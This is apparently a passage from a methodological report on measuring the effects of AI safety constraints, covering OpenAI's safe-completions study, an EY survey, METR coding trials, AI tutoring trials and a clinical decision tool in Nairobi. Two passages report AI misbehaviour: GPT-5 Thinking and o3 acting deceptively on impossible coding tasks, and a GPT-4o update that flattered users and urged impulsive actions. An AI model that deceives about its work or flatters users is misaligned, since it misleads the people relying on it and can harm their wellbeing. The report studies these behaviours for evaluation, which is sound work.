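OpenAI's web summary of the research features the first comparison, with the caption "GPT‑5 Thinking is both safer and more helpful than OpenAI o3". The caption is true of the products, but it is poor evidence about the safety method. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5 Thinking made errors in a 65% smaller share of its factual claims than o3 did. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, GPT-5 Thinking was deceptive 17% of the time and o3 47%. Improvements like these would make a model more helpful under either safety method. Product comparisons can also make a method look worse than it is.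 The faster model, gpt-5-main, also uses safe-completions, but it did significantly worse than its predecessor GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content.

The controlled comparison is much better evidence. It shows a 23-point lead in helpfulness, almost the same as the 24 points between the products, so greater capability isn't needed to explain the gain. The difference in safety rating is about half that between the products (0.06 against 0.13), so part of GPT-5 Thinking's improvement in safety may have other causes.

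But both models in the controlled pair have a safety constraint. OpenAI showed that a model is more helpful under one constraint than under the other, which is useful to anyone choosing between them. To show that the constraint itself makes a model more helpful, OpenAI would need a third model with the same general training and no safety training. OpenAI also relaxed its policy on illicit behaviour, so that a model could, for example, give a broad overview of how car thieves work. If the refusal-trained model learned the older policy, some of the gain came from looser limits rather than a better way of applying them.

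### Scoring only the safe answers

OpenAI also used a language model to grade answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts. GPT-5 Thinking's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on prompts that could have an innocent or a harmful purpose and by 10 points on plainly malicious prompts. The grader also rated helpfulness from 1 to 4. OpenAI averaged these ratings only over answers judged safe, to avoid crediting a model for helping with something dangerous, so the averages for two models can cover different prompts.

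Suppose two models each answer ten prompts. Both give safe answers to the six easy prompts, and each of these answers scores 3. On the four difficult prompts, the older model gives unsafe answers, which are excluded from its average, while the newer model gives safe ones.

| | Six easy prompts | Four difficult prompts | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 3 | unsafe, not scored | 3.0 |
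| Newer model, cautious on difficult prompts | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Newer model, thorough on difficult prompts | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |

The two models are equally helpful on the prompts where both can be scored. But the newer model's average is 0.4 lower or 0.4 higher than the older model's, depending on how it handles the prompts that are missing from the older model's average. If it handles them cautiously, its average is lower because it has become safer.

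Social scientists call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, which means selecting cases by something the treatment may have changed. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that scholars often distort their own experimental results this way. Coppock (2019) discusses a close parallel, in which researchers emailed American election officials under Latino and non-Latino white names to ask how to vote. Officials replied to 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others, and the researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. If the least friendly officials ignored only the emails with Latino names, the replies to those emails would make officials seem friendlier to Latinos than they were.

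Medical researchers meet the same problem when some patients die before anyone can measure their quality of life. Zehavi and Nevo (2021) explain in *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* that one remedy is to estimate the effect among patients who would survive under either treatment. Researchers can't see what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment, so they need further assumptions to identify those patients. The comparison is much easier with language models, because researchers can give both models the same prompts and compare helpfulness where both answer safely. They should also report how many prompts this leaves out.

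In OpenAI's controlled experiment, safe-completions raised average helpfulness on malicious prompts by more than 1 point, while the share of safe answers stayed about the same. A change in which prompts count is unlikely to produce a gap that large. The scoring scale may account for more of it, because a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal that teaches the user something about safety scores 2. The gains on benign and ambiguous prompts were small enough that a shift in the mix of prompts could matter. The human reviews avoid this problem because reviewers compared two answers to the same prompt, whether or not the answers were safe.

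### The EY survey of executives

Companies differ in more ways than models do, and researchers cannot create two companies that differ only in how they govern AI. In the summer of 2025, EY surveyed 975 senior executives with some responsibility for AI, working in 21 countries at companies with annual revenue above US$1 billion. EY's press release, *companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025), reports that executives whose companies had real-time monitoring were 34% more likely than the others to report better revenue growth, and 65% more likely to report better cost savings.

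These are relative figures. Overall, 54% of respondents reported better revenue growth and 48% reported cost savings. If 70% of the companies had real-time monitoring, the 34% would mean that about 58% of companies with monitoring and 44% of those without it reported better revenue growth. For cost savings, the shares would be about 54% and 33%.

Both figures refer to real-time monitoring alone, but GRC Report's *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business* also credits them to oversight committees. EY's British press release, *Responsible AI governance boosts business performance* (2025), gives separate figures for committees, but they come from a sample of only 100 UK respondents. Its statement that those with a committee "reported 35% more revenue growth" probably confuses the chance of reporting an improvement with the size of the improvement. Neither safeguard is necessarily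 a constraint. Monitoring limits what an AI system does only if a person or program acts on the problems it finds.

EY, which sells consulting services, describes a correlation in its global press release. Its longer article, *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, goes further, calling responsible AI "a performance lever" and adding that "the latest data proves it". The data has at least three other possible explanations.

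One problem is that the same person reported both the safeguards and the results. Suppose half of the executives are optimists who answer yes to 80% of questions about their company's achievements, and the other half are sceptics who answer yes to 40%, whatever the truth is. Two thirds of those who report having monitoring will also report better revenue growth, compared with half of those who report no monitoring. The first group is 33% more likely to report an improvement, which is almost exactly EY's figure, even though monitoring has no effect in this example.

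EY's own findings give some reason to doubt the answers about safeguards. EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025), which covers an earlier wave of the survey, found a large gap between executives' confidence in their AI systems and the controls their companies had. In the later wave, only 12% of respondents matched the right controls to all five risks they were shown. The survey was anonymous, so outsiders can't check the answers against company accounts.

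Success with AI may also lead companies to adopt safeguards. A company that already earns money from AI can afford to monitor it, and has more to monitor and more to lose from a failure than a company with two small pilot projects. EY asked about safeguards and results at the same time, so its data cannot show which came first.

Finally, some organisations are further along with AI than others. EY found that 74% of technology, media and telecoms companies had an oversight committee, compared with 61% of companies in other industries. If technology companies also get more out of AI, for instance because their staff know how to use it, companies with committees will do better on average even if the committees contribute nothing. Comparing companies within one industry would remove the difference between industries, but some companies would still be better managed than others.

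EY's explanation, that good governance reassures anxious employees, builds customers' loyalty and prevents expensive failures, could still be right for some companies. The survey offers some support for the claim about failures. Companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks had on average 4.5 of the 10 correct controls in place, while those that had lost $1 million or less had 6.4. Better controls may have prevented losses, though good managers could also account for both the better controls and the smaller losses. And if companies add monitoring after a costly failure, a survey like this one could understate the benefit of monitoring.

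### Designs that break the link

The simplest solution is to keep the model the same. A filter or an approval step sits outside the model, so an operator can switch it off without changing anything else. Capability is then identical in both arms, so δ is zero and the bias disappears. Ren and colleagues mention holding the model constant as an established norm for testing safety methods, but warn that later researchers often ignore such norms.

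Developers can't switch off a constraint they have trained into a model, but they can compare the model before and after the training. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses this comparison to measure how much reasoning ability is lost to safety training. *Safety Tax* (2025) did the same and found significant losses on three reasoning tests. Training on direct refusals made models safer than the alternative did but reduced their accuracy more. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found a loss with ordinary safety training, but a different version of the training data preserved most of the model's reasoning ability with comparable or better safety. So at least part of the loss came from the training material rather than the safer behaviour. This is a weakness of before-and-after comparisons, since any extra training can damage a model. OpenAI's controlled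 pair is better in this respect because both models had the same amount of safety training.

When researchers have only observational data, repeated measurements of the same models can remove some of the bias. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the combinations of model and language, attacks succeeded less often where general-knowledge scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.47. The correlation fell to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted the averages for each model and each language, so almost all of the apparent link came from differences between models and between languages.

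An organisation can do something similar by introducing a constraint in stages. Suppose a company with twelve branches adds an approval step to three of them each month, in random order. In the first month, output per worker at the first three branches rises from 24 tasks to 25. At the nine branches still waiting, it rises from 20 to 23, because everyone is getting better at using the AI. The estimated constraint effect is

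(25 − 24) − (23 − 20) = −2

Comparing the two groups only after the change would have given +2, because the first three branches were already better. Subtracting each branch's earlier output removes any difference between branches that stays the same over time, including differences in the quality of their managers.

The calculation assumes that without the approval step, output at the first three branches would have grown as much as it did elsewhere. Random order makes that true on average. With only three branches, chance can still produce a large error, which the later stages help to reduce. If managers instead start with the branches that are improving fastest, the bias returns. The company also needs to keep some branches waiting long enough to measure the effect, because once every branch has the approval step, none are left for comparison.

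## Cooperative sites, willing users and chosen tasks

If a company introduces a constraint at its branches in random order, the branches can be compared with one another, but the company may still differ from those that never agreed to a study. An organisation decides whether to take part, its staff or students decide whether to join and stay, and in some trials they also choose which tasks to submit. They often have some idea of how much they stand to gain or lose. A result that is right for everyone in the trial can therefore be wrong for the people to whom readers apply it. This gap is called site selection when it concerns places, but the arithmetic is the same for people and tasks.

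### What volunteering does to an average

Let τ be the constraint effect at one site, and let P be 1 if the site takes part in the study and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance of P and τ is positive if sites with larger effects are more likely to take part, and negative if they are less likely to. By definition,

Cov(P, τ) = E[Pτ] − E[P] × E[τ]

If p is the share of sites that take part, then E[P] = p, and E[Pτ] is p times the average effect among participants. Dividing both sides by p gives

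E[τ | P = 1] − E[τ] = Cov(P, τ) / p

The left side is the average effect among participants minus the average effect at all sites. A reader who applies the study's result to all sites makes an error of this size.

Suppose ten companies could test an approval step, and the three most eager volunteer. The table gives invented effects on how many tasks each worker finishes per week.

| | Three keenest sites | Other seven sites | All ten |
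|---|---|---|---|
| Effect at each site | +4, +3, +2 | +1, +1, 0, 0, −1, −2, −3 | |
| Average effect | +3.0 | −0.6 | +0.5 |

Here E[Pτ] is 9/10 = 0.9 and p × E[τ] is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the covariance is 0.75. Dividing by 0.3 gives 2.5, which is the gap between +3.0 and +0.5. This gap would not shrink even if each of the three volunteers ran a flawless randomised trial on thousands of workers.

Sites that are eager to join a study can have smaller effects than other sites. At a well-run company, staff may already catch most of the AI's mistakes, so an approval step mainly slows them down. If the volunteers were the three companies with effects of −1, −2 and −3, the study would understate the constraint effect by 2.5 tasks. The direction of the bias is often hard to guess. Some clinics in Nairobi that tested an AI assistant had already invested in digital systems, which could have made the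 assistant easier to use or left less for it to improve.

The same error can also be written as

r × σ × √((1 − p) / p)

where r is the correlation between taking part and the effect, and σ is the standard deviation of the effect across sites. The square root equals 1 when half the sites take part and 7 when only 2% do. Very low participation is common. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, looked at a database of 1,903 microfinance institutions, which lend small sums to poor people, and found that about 2% had worked with researchers on randomised trials. At that rate, a correlation of just 0.1 produces an error of 0.7 standard deviations.

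### What happened in 111 energy trials

Measuring this error requires many trials of the same treatment at different sites. Allcott, in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, found them in energy conservation. Opower worked with American electricity suppliers to send households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and gave tips for saving energy. By February 2013, 111 randomised trials of these letters had covered 8.6 million households.

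In the first ten trials, the letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.7%. Allcott used data on their 508,000 households to predict the savings at the next 101 sites. One method predicted savings of about 1.7% and another about 1.9%, but the average was 1.26%. The predictions were a third to a half too high, an error worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year of a national programme. The higher prediction came from adjusting for differences between households. More of the later homes had electric heating, and such homes had saved more in the early trials, so the method predicted that savings would rise, but they fell.

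Allcott traced part of the fall to which suppliers and customers took part first. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up early, and their customers responded more to the letters. Many suppliers also began with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut. For-profit suppliers tended to join later, and their letters had smaller effects. Little of the difference between early and late suppliers seems to have been deliberate, because neither Opower nor the suppliers knew at first how well the letters would work.

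These numbers don't show how large the error would be for an AI constraint, but the mechanism could easily be the same. A company whose staff care about safety may be more likely to test an approval step, and its reviewers may also do the job better. Allcott gives a medical example in which sites were chosen for skill. In the 1990s, two large trials of surgery on the carotid artery in the neck accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

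Randomised trials are still worth running despite these problems. In the energy data, randomised trials at other sites predicted a site's savings better than a non-randomised study at the site itself did.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

Selection worked in the other direction in a trial of AI coding tools (METR, 2026). METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found in early 2025 that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025 it began a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

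This time, the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less. Both intervals included zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

METR thinks the second trial probably understates how much AI helps. An increasing share of programmers didn't want to do half their work without AI, so some of those most enthusiastic about it never joined. Of those METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

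Suppose programmers withhold 40% of their tasks from a trial, and AI would save 30% of the time on those but only 5% on the rest. The average saving across all tasks would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%, but the trial's estimate would be 5%.

The 40% is invented, and METR's 30% to 50% is a share of programmers, not of tasks. METR believes that selection affected only a minority of programmers and a minority of tasks. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a time saving of 6% overall, with 12% on tasks that programmers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI and 5% on the others. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that these resembled the cases where AI helped most, which raised the overall figure to 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour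 a large saving, so the 20% shows how large a saving selection could have hidden and is not an estimate of the true effect.

METR compared AI with no AI, but a trial of a constraint could have the same problem. If a trial randomly assigns whether a coding agent needs approval for every command, the programmers who would lose the most time to approvals may stay away or submit only simple tasks. The trial would then underestimate how much time the constraint takes. In a hospital, the nurses most worried about an unconstrained system's mistakes might refuse to join a trial that could assign them to use it. If their patients are the ones a constraint would protect most, the trial will miss much of the constraint's benefit.

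### Uptake in ordinary schools and universities

Even at a site that agrees to take part, people may not use the product. In the Sierra Leone trial, where teachers built lessons around Gemini, uptake was 69%. In two larger American trials, students had an AI tutor but mostly decided for themselves whether to ask it for help.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. Within each school, they randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy, a maths practice website, in their daily remedial sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gives hints but withholds answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other maths software. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 30 instructors at the University of Maryland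 to teach their courses with or without an AI assistant.

| | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Behind in maths, about 11 to 14 years old | Undergraduates in many subjects |
| AI tutor | Khanmigo, which withholds answers | GPT-4o assistant, which answers directly by default |
| Setting | Supervised daily sessions | Students' own time and choice |
| Used it at least once | 96% | About 15% |
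| Effect of access, in standard deviations | +0.06 to +0.08 in maths per school year | −0.37 in final grades |

The 96% figure makes Khanmigo look more popular than it was. It covers 563 students with activated accounts whose records the researchers could match. The median student messaged the tutor on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor is ready for a keen student but that most students don't use it that way. He and Low found that the gains were about what Khan Academy practice produces without an AI tutor.

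Khanmigo withheld answers from everyone in the trial, so the trial can't show whether students would have used it more if it had given them answers. Even so, a summary of press coverage from EdWorkingPapers, which published the study, describes it as finding that students largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers. In Maryland, few students used the assistant even though it usually gave direct answers. According to *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026), only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students towards an answer.

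The large loss in Maryland is hard to explain by students' use of the assistant. For the 15% who tried it to account for the whole effect, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15), and about 40% of them had only one session. Bartanen, an education professor, argues that the result is implausible on its face for this reason. Access may have changed courses in other ways, for example by leading instructors to offer less help themselves. With only 15 instructors in each group, chance differences in teaching or grading could also have affected the result. The −0.37 comes from sections of the same course. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, gives an estimate of −0.29 across all courses, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.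 *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university is still holding off on a wider release.

These trials don't show how much uptake depends on the site. Opower's letters were nearly the same everywhere, so Allcott could attribute differences in their effects to the places and households that received them. The tutoring trials differ in product, age group, subject, supervision and amount of use. The Tennessee students averaged 30 minutes of Khan Academy practice a week, while most Maryland students never opened the assistant. "Uptake" can also mean either one message or regular use. To learn how much the site matters, researchers would need to offer the same tutor for the same amount of time at sites that volunteered and sites that did not.

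Setting aside time for an AI tool may not be enough to get people to use it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools. Nearly half of the students working on their own never used the platform, even though they had sessions set aside for it. Adding a human tutor to encourage students raised average use by 1 to 4 minutes a week.

An AI tool may work better when the instructor is committed to it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Instructors who design a tool for their own course are probably more committed to it than those who receive one from the university, so the gain might not carry over to their colleagues. But the tools also differed, and a tool built for one course may simply teach that course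 better.

### Effects on users and effects on everyone

When uptake is low, looking only at the people who used the product can mislead. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor available to 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay points out that the more frequent users may have been more motivated and might have done better anyway.

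Oreopoulos and Low avoid that comparison. Their main estimate covers the students in the chosen grades who had been placed in remedial sessions during the trial, including those who had since left. In the second year, the programme raised these students' scores by an average of 0.084 standard deviations. But on average only 61% of them were still in the sessions, because students leave when they catch up. Dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives an effect of about 0.14 on participants. This calculation still relies on random assignment, but it assumes that students who have left get no further benefit. If they do, 0.14 is too high.

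Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, calls 0.14 the number he wants to "anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. That figure is reasonable for a school that can keep students in the sessions all year, but a district planning to introduce the same programme should expect something closer to 0.08 across all the students it places in the sessions. Neither figure is the effect of using Khanmigo, because participation here means attending the sessions.

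### Frustrated users and unapproved tools

A constraint can change who remains in the data. Suppose 100 employees use an AI assistant, which saves 60 of them four hours a week each and the other 40 one hour each. The company then adds a filter that reduces each user's savings by half an hour a week, and 30 of the 40 employees who had been saving one hour stop using the assistant.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
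|---|---|---|
| People using the assistant | 100 | 70 |
| Total hours saved per week | 280 | 215 |
| Average per user | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Average per original user | 2.8 | 2.15 |

Everyone is worse off, but the average benefit per active user has gone up. A company that tracks only active users would conclude that the filter had made the assistant more useful.

User dropout can also hide a constraint's benefit. If an unconstrained assistant makes serious mistakes and the people harmed by them stop using it, the remaining users will be those it served well. This makes the unconstrained arm look better than it was and the constraint look less valuable.

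People may also leave an intervention because it worked. In Tennessee, 40% of the students in the sample had left remedial sessions by the last term. If the programme worked, more students in the grades that used it would pass the threshold for leaving, and those still in the sessions would be the ones it had helped least. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept every student in the analysis after their first term in remedial sessions, whether or not they stayed. Among students still in the sessions, those in the programme had started significantly behind the control group. In this case, dropping the students who left barely changed the estimated effect, but nobody could have known that in advance.

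Some participants drop out of a study altogether. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of an AI science tutor, 33.2% of the control group and 27.7% of the tutoring group missed the final test. The tutoring group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher. To check whether unequal dropout explains this gain, researchers can remove the extra students who stayed in the tutoring group, about 7.6% of its test-takers, assuming first that they were its best students and then that they were its worst. If scores follow a bell curve, the gain becomes about 0.18 in the first case and 0.48 in the second, before allowing for chance. Unequal dropout alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, provided that everyone who stayed in the control group would also have stayed in the tutoring group.

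Employees who give up on a constrained assistant may switch to an unapproved one, such as a chatbot on a personal phone. Suppose the 30 employees who abandoned the filtered assistant each save an hour a week this way. The original 100 now save 245 hours in total, so the filter appears to reduce the time saved by 35 hours rather than 65. The 35-hour figure is correct for this company, but it depends on employees breaking the rules. The company may also overrate the filter's safety, because it can't see the risky requests that employees now make elsewhere.

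Unapproved tools can also make a constrained product look worse. At Firm A in the opening example, workers finished 20 tasks a week without AI, 26 with unconstrained AI and 24 with the constrained version. If 40% of the no-AI group secretly use an unconstrained chatbot, that group averages 22.4 tasks, and the measured benefit of the constrained system falls from 4 tasks to 1.6.

Company logs don't record AI use on personal phones, and staff may not admit to breaking a rule. Researchers should therefore ask staff in every arm of a trial, anonymously, about their use of other AI tools, and measure all the work they finish, not just what they do in the approved system.

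### Choosing sites and keeping track of refusals

Researchers can reduce site selection bias by listing all the places where they want the result to apply, such as every secondary school in a district or every branch of a bank, and inviting a random sample of them. Allcott found that randomly chosen sites predicted the average effect across all 111 energy trials better than the same number of sites that had joined earliest. Adjusting for the characteristics of the early sites was unreliable when there were fewer than about 25 of them.

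Sites invited at random can still refuse to take part. When the American government evaluated a job-training programme in the 1980s, its researchers approached 200 sites and only 16 eventually agreed. Researchers should publish the number of refusals, the reasons given and what they know about the sites that refused, so that readers can work out how much the refusals could affect the result. Suppose 60 of 80 invited companies take part and gain an average of 1 task per worker. If the effect at the other 20 is between −3 and +3, the average for all 80 is between 0 and 1.5. If only 20 companies had taken part, with the same average gain, the range would be from −2 to +2.5.

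The same applies to sites that drop out later. Oreopoulos and Low started with 20 schools and explain why they excluded two. Staff at one had moved students between grades in violation of the random assignment. The other had too few staff to run remedial sessions, so the programme would probably have achieved little there. Without that school, the results may give a slightly favourable picture of what a district can expect.

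Researchers can draw a random sample of tasks from a team's normal queue instead of asking people to choose which ones to submit. Where that isn't possible, participants can record the tasks they withhold and how long they expect each to take. METR is considering fixed tasks, higher pay and shorter, more intensive trials. It has also considered assigning each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This design would remove much of the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more programmers might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

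Finally, researchers should analyse results by intention to treat, which is much easier when the outcome data don't come from the AI product. The Tennessee district tested students in both groups three times a year, so Oreopoulos and Low could follow those who had left the sessions. A company can do the same with its ordinary records of finished work, as long as it keeps collecting them for employees who have stopped using the assistant.

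## Ratings, records and real outcomes

Keeping everyone in the analysis only helps if the study measures something that matters. A constraint can raise one measure and lower another. Suppose a clinic's AI assistant stops suggesting antibiotics for colds. Patients may rate the clinic lower and buy the drugs elsewhere, while the clinic's records show fewer antibiotic prescriptions and everyone recovers as fast as before. Whether the constraint appears to help would then depend on which of these the researchers measured.

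Five kinds of measure are common, listed here from the easiest to collect to the most meaningful: use and return visits, satisfaction, self-reported benefit, the quality of the work record, and the final result. The first four are proxy outcomes, which stand in for the final result. Their meaning can change with the setting. A chatbot company counts a user's return the next day as a success, while a clinic counts a patient's return with the same symptoms as a failure.

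| Measure | How a constraint can look too good | How a constraint can look too bad |
|---|---|---|
| Use and return visits | People come back because the first answer was incomplete | People get what they need and leave sooner |
| Satisfaction | Those it blocked don't fill in the survey | People resent a refusal that protected them |
| Self-reported benefit | Staff feel safer and assume they work better | Delays are easy to remember, and prevented accidents are invisible |
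| Work record | The system improves the record that reviewers read | Fuller records reveal errors that used to stay hidden |
| Final result | The study ends before a later harm appears | Bad results are too rare to show a real improvement |

Let M be the proxy, Y the final result and D everything else that affects the proxy. In the simplest case, M = λY + D, where λ is the change in the proxy when the result improves by one unit. The constraint then changes the proxy by

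E[M(C) − M(U)] = λ × E[Y(C) − Y(U)] + E[D(C) − D(U)]

Suppose users rate a health chatbot out of 100, and each day of illness it spares them adds 2 points. A constraint makes it send more people to a doctor, which spares the average user one day of illness but annoys users enough to take off 5 points. The average rating falls by 3 points (2 × 1 − 5 = −3), although users are better off.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

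In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, three days after finishing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, a tendency to please that researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

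Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used it. These results were favourable, and so were those of the automated tests, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

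Training that discourages flattery is a safety constraint here because it limits the model's behavior to prevent harms such as emotional over-reliance. The update loosened that constraint, and the people who tried it approved. A study that relied on the same ratings could have concluded that restraining flattery made ChatGPT less useful.

OpenAI published no figures from the user test and did not measure whether anyone's life went better or worse. It concluded that the model was worse based on its own judgement and its written rules for how models should behave. The update also combined several changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data. Ratings still have some value, since OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

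OpenAI promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people tire of flattery or regret acting on it, but someone who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied for a long time. OpenAI later went further, committing to hold back a model because of its behaviour even when user tests look good.

### Programmers who felt faster

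People who report a benefit are comparing what happened with what they think would have happened otherwise, and they can be badly wrong. METR's first trial of AI coding tools found that the tools slowed programmers down, and METR also asked the programmers what they thought. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

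The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this means they believed they had taken about 80 minutes with it but had actually taken 119. Outside experts did no better, as economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

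Participants also reported the task times themselves, but noting how long a task took is easier than guessing how long it would have taken under the other condition. Screen recordings also allowed some checking.

The 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025, and later evidence suggests that programmers now work faster with AI than they did then. Self-reports are still hard to interpret. In a survey from May 2026 (METR, 2026), respondents put the median gain in speed at 3 times, but the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Gains in speed can exceed gains in value if people use AI for extra work that matters less. Some developers in METR's second trial also said that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI, and measuring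 only time would miss this effect.

None of these studies varied a safety constraint, but the same mistake could affect one that did. A programmer who is asked to approve forty commands a day will remember the interruptions, but may not notice if one of them prevented the loss of a database. Another programmer may feel reassured by the requests and overrate them.

Counts of output can also mislead. Becker and colleagues criticise earlier studies that counted lines of code or pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for review. AI can write longer code that does the same job, and programmers can split the same work into more pull requests. An approval step might lead them to submit fewer, larger pull requests, which would look like a drop in output even if they did the same amount of work. In METR's trial, developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, so AI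 could not change what counted as a task.

### AI Consult and errors in the notes

Two studies of one medical tool show how much the last two measures, the work record and the final result, can differ. AI Consult reads the notes that clinicians type into an electronic record and responds with a green, yellow or red signal. Penda Health uses the tool in clinics it runs in and around Nairobi, and presents it as a safety net that leaves clinicians in control. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they can then ignore it. The AI cannot prescribe a drug or order a test.

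Penda's clinicians had to open an earlier version of the tool themselves. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians did this in 47% of consultations over three months. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 of these visits judged the AI's response helpful in 86%, but the clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62%. Reassurance may have some value, but neither the usage rate nor the helpfulness rating shows how often the tool changed anything.

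The newer version runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without it over 39,849 visits. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Then 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. The error rates in the table come from dividing the published absolute reductions by the relative ones.

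| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Errors in choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Errors in diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Errors in treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |
| Patients not feeling better at follow-up | 4.3% | 3.8% | 12% (not significant) |

The physicians judged that clinicians without the tool made a treatment error in more than half of visits. Yet over 95% of the patients who answered a call eight days later felt better. Many illnesses in primary care clear up whatever the clinician does, so even a large fall in errors may have little effect on recovery.

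The share of patients not feeling better fell by about as much, in relative terms, as treatment errors did. This could be a real benefit or chance, because the published intervals for the two groups imply anything from a drop of about 1.3 percentage points to a rise of 0.3 points. About 60% of patients gave no answer, and Korom and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

Clinicians were much more certain that the tool helped. All 36 who had it and answered a survey said it improved their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. But 37% of the clinicians with the tool did not answer. Clinicians also gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the AI responses they rated, but they rated only one in eight of those they received.

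### How notes can improve without the care

A physician reviewing a note can judge only what the clinician wrote down. Suppose clinicians make errors in 30 of 100 visits, and in another 20 they do the right thing but forget to record it. The reviewer counts 50 errors. If a tool reminds clinicians to write more and they record 10 of those 20 actions, the count falls by 20%, to 40, even though care hasn't changed.

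Care can also improve without the number of recorded errors falling. If a tool prevents 6 errors while fuller notes reveal 6 others that shorter notes would have hidden, the count stays the same.

Several findings suggest that better writing explains part of the gain at Penda. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest reduction was in errors of history-taking, which depend heavily on what the clinician records. The reduction in treatment errors was even larger, at 19% to 22%, when OpenAI's models graded the notes instead of physicians. The tool that had coached clinicians on their notes was also a language model, and Korom and colleagues suggest that the larger reduction may reflect Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it.

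Better writing probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the record also lists the drugs that clinicians prescribed, and the physicians found fewer inappropriate ones in the AI group. But this judgement depends partly on the notes, since an antibiotic can look unnecessary if the clinician left out the symptom that justified it. The study cannot separate better notes from better care.

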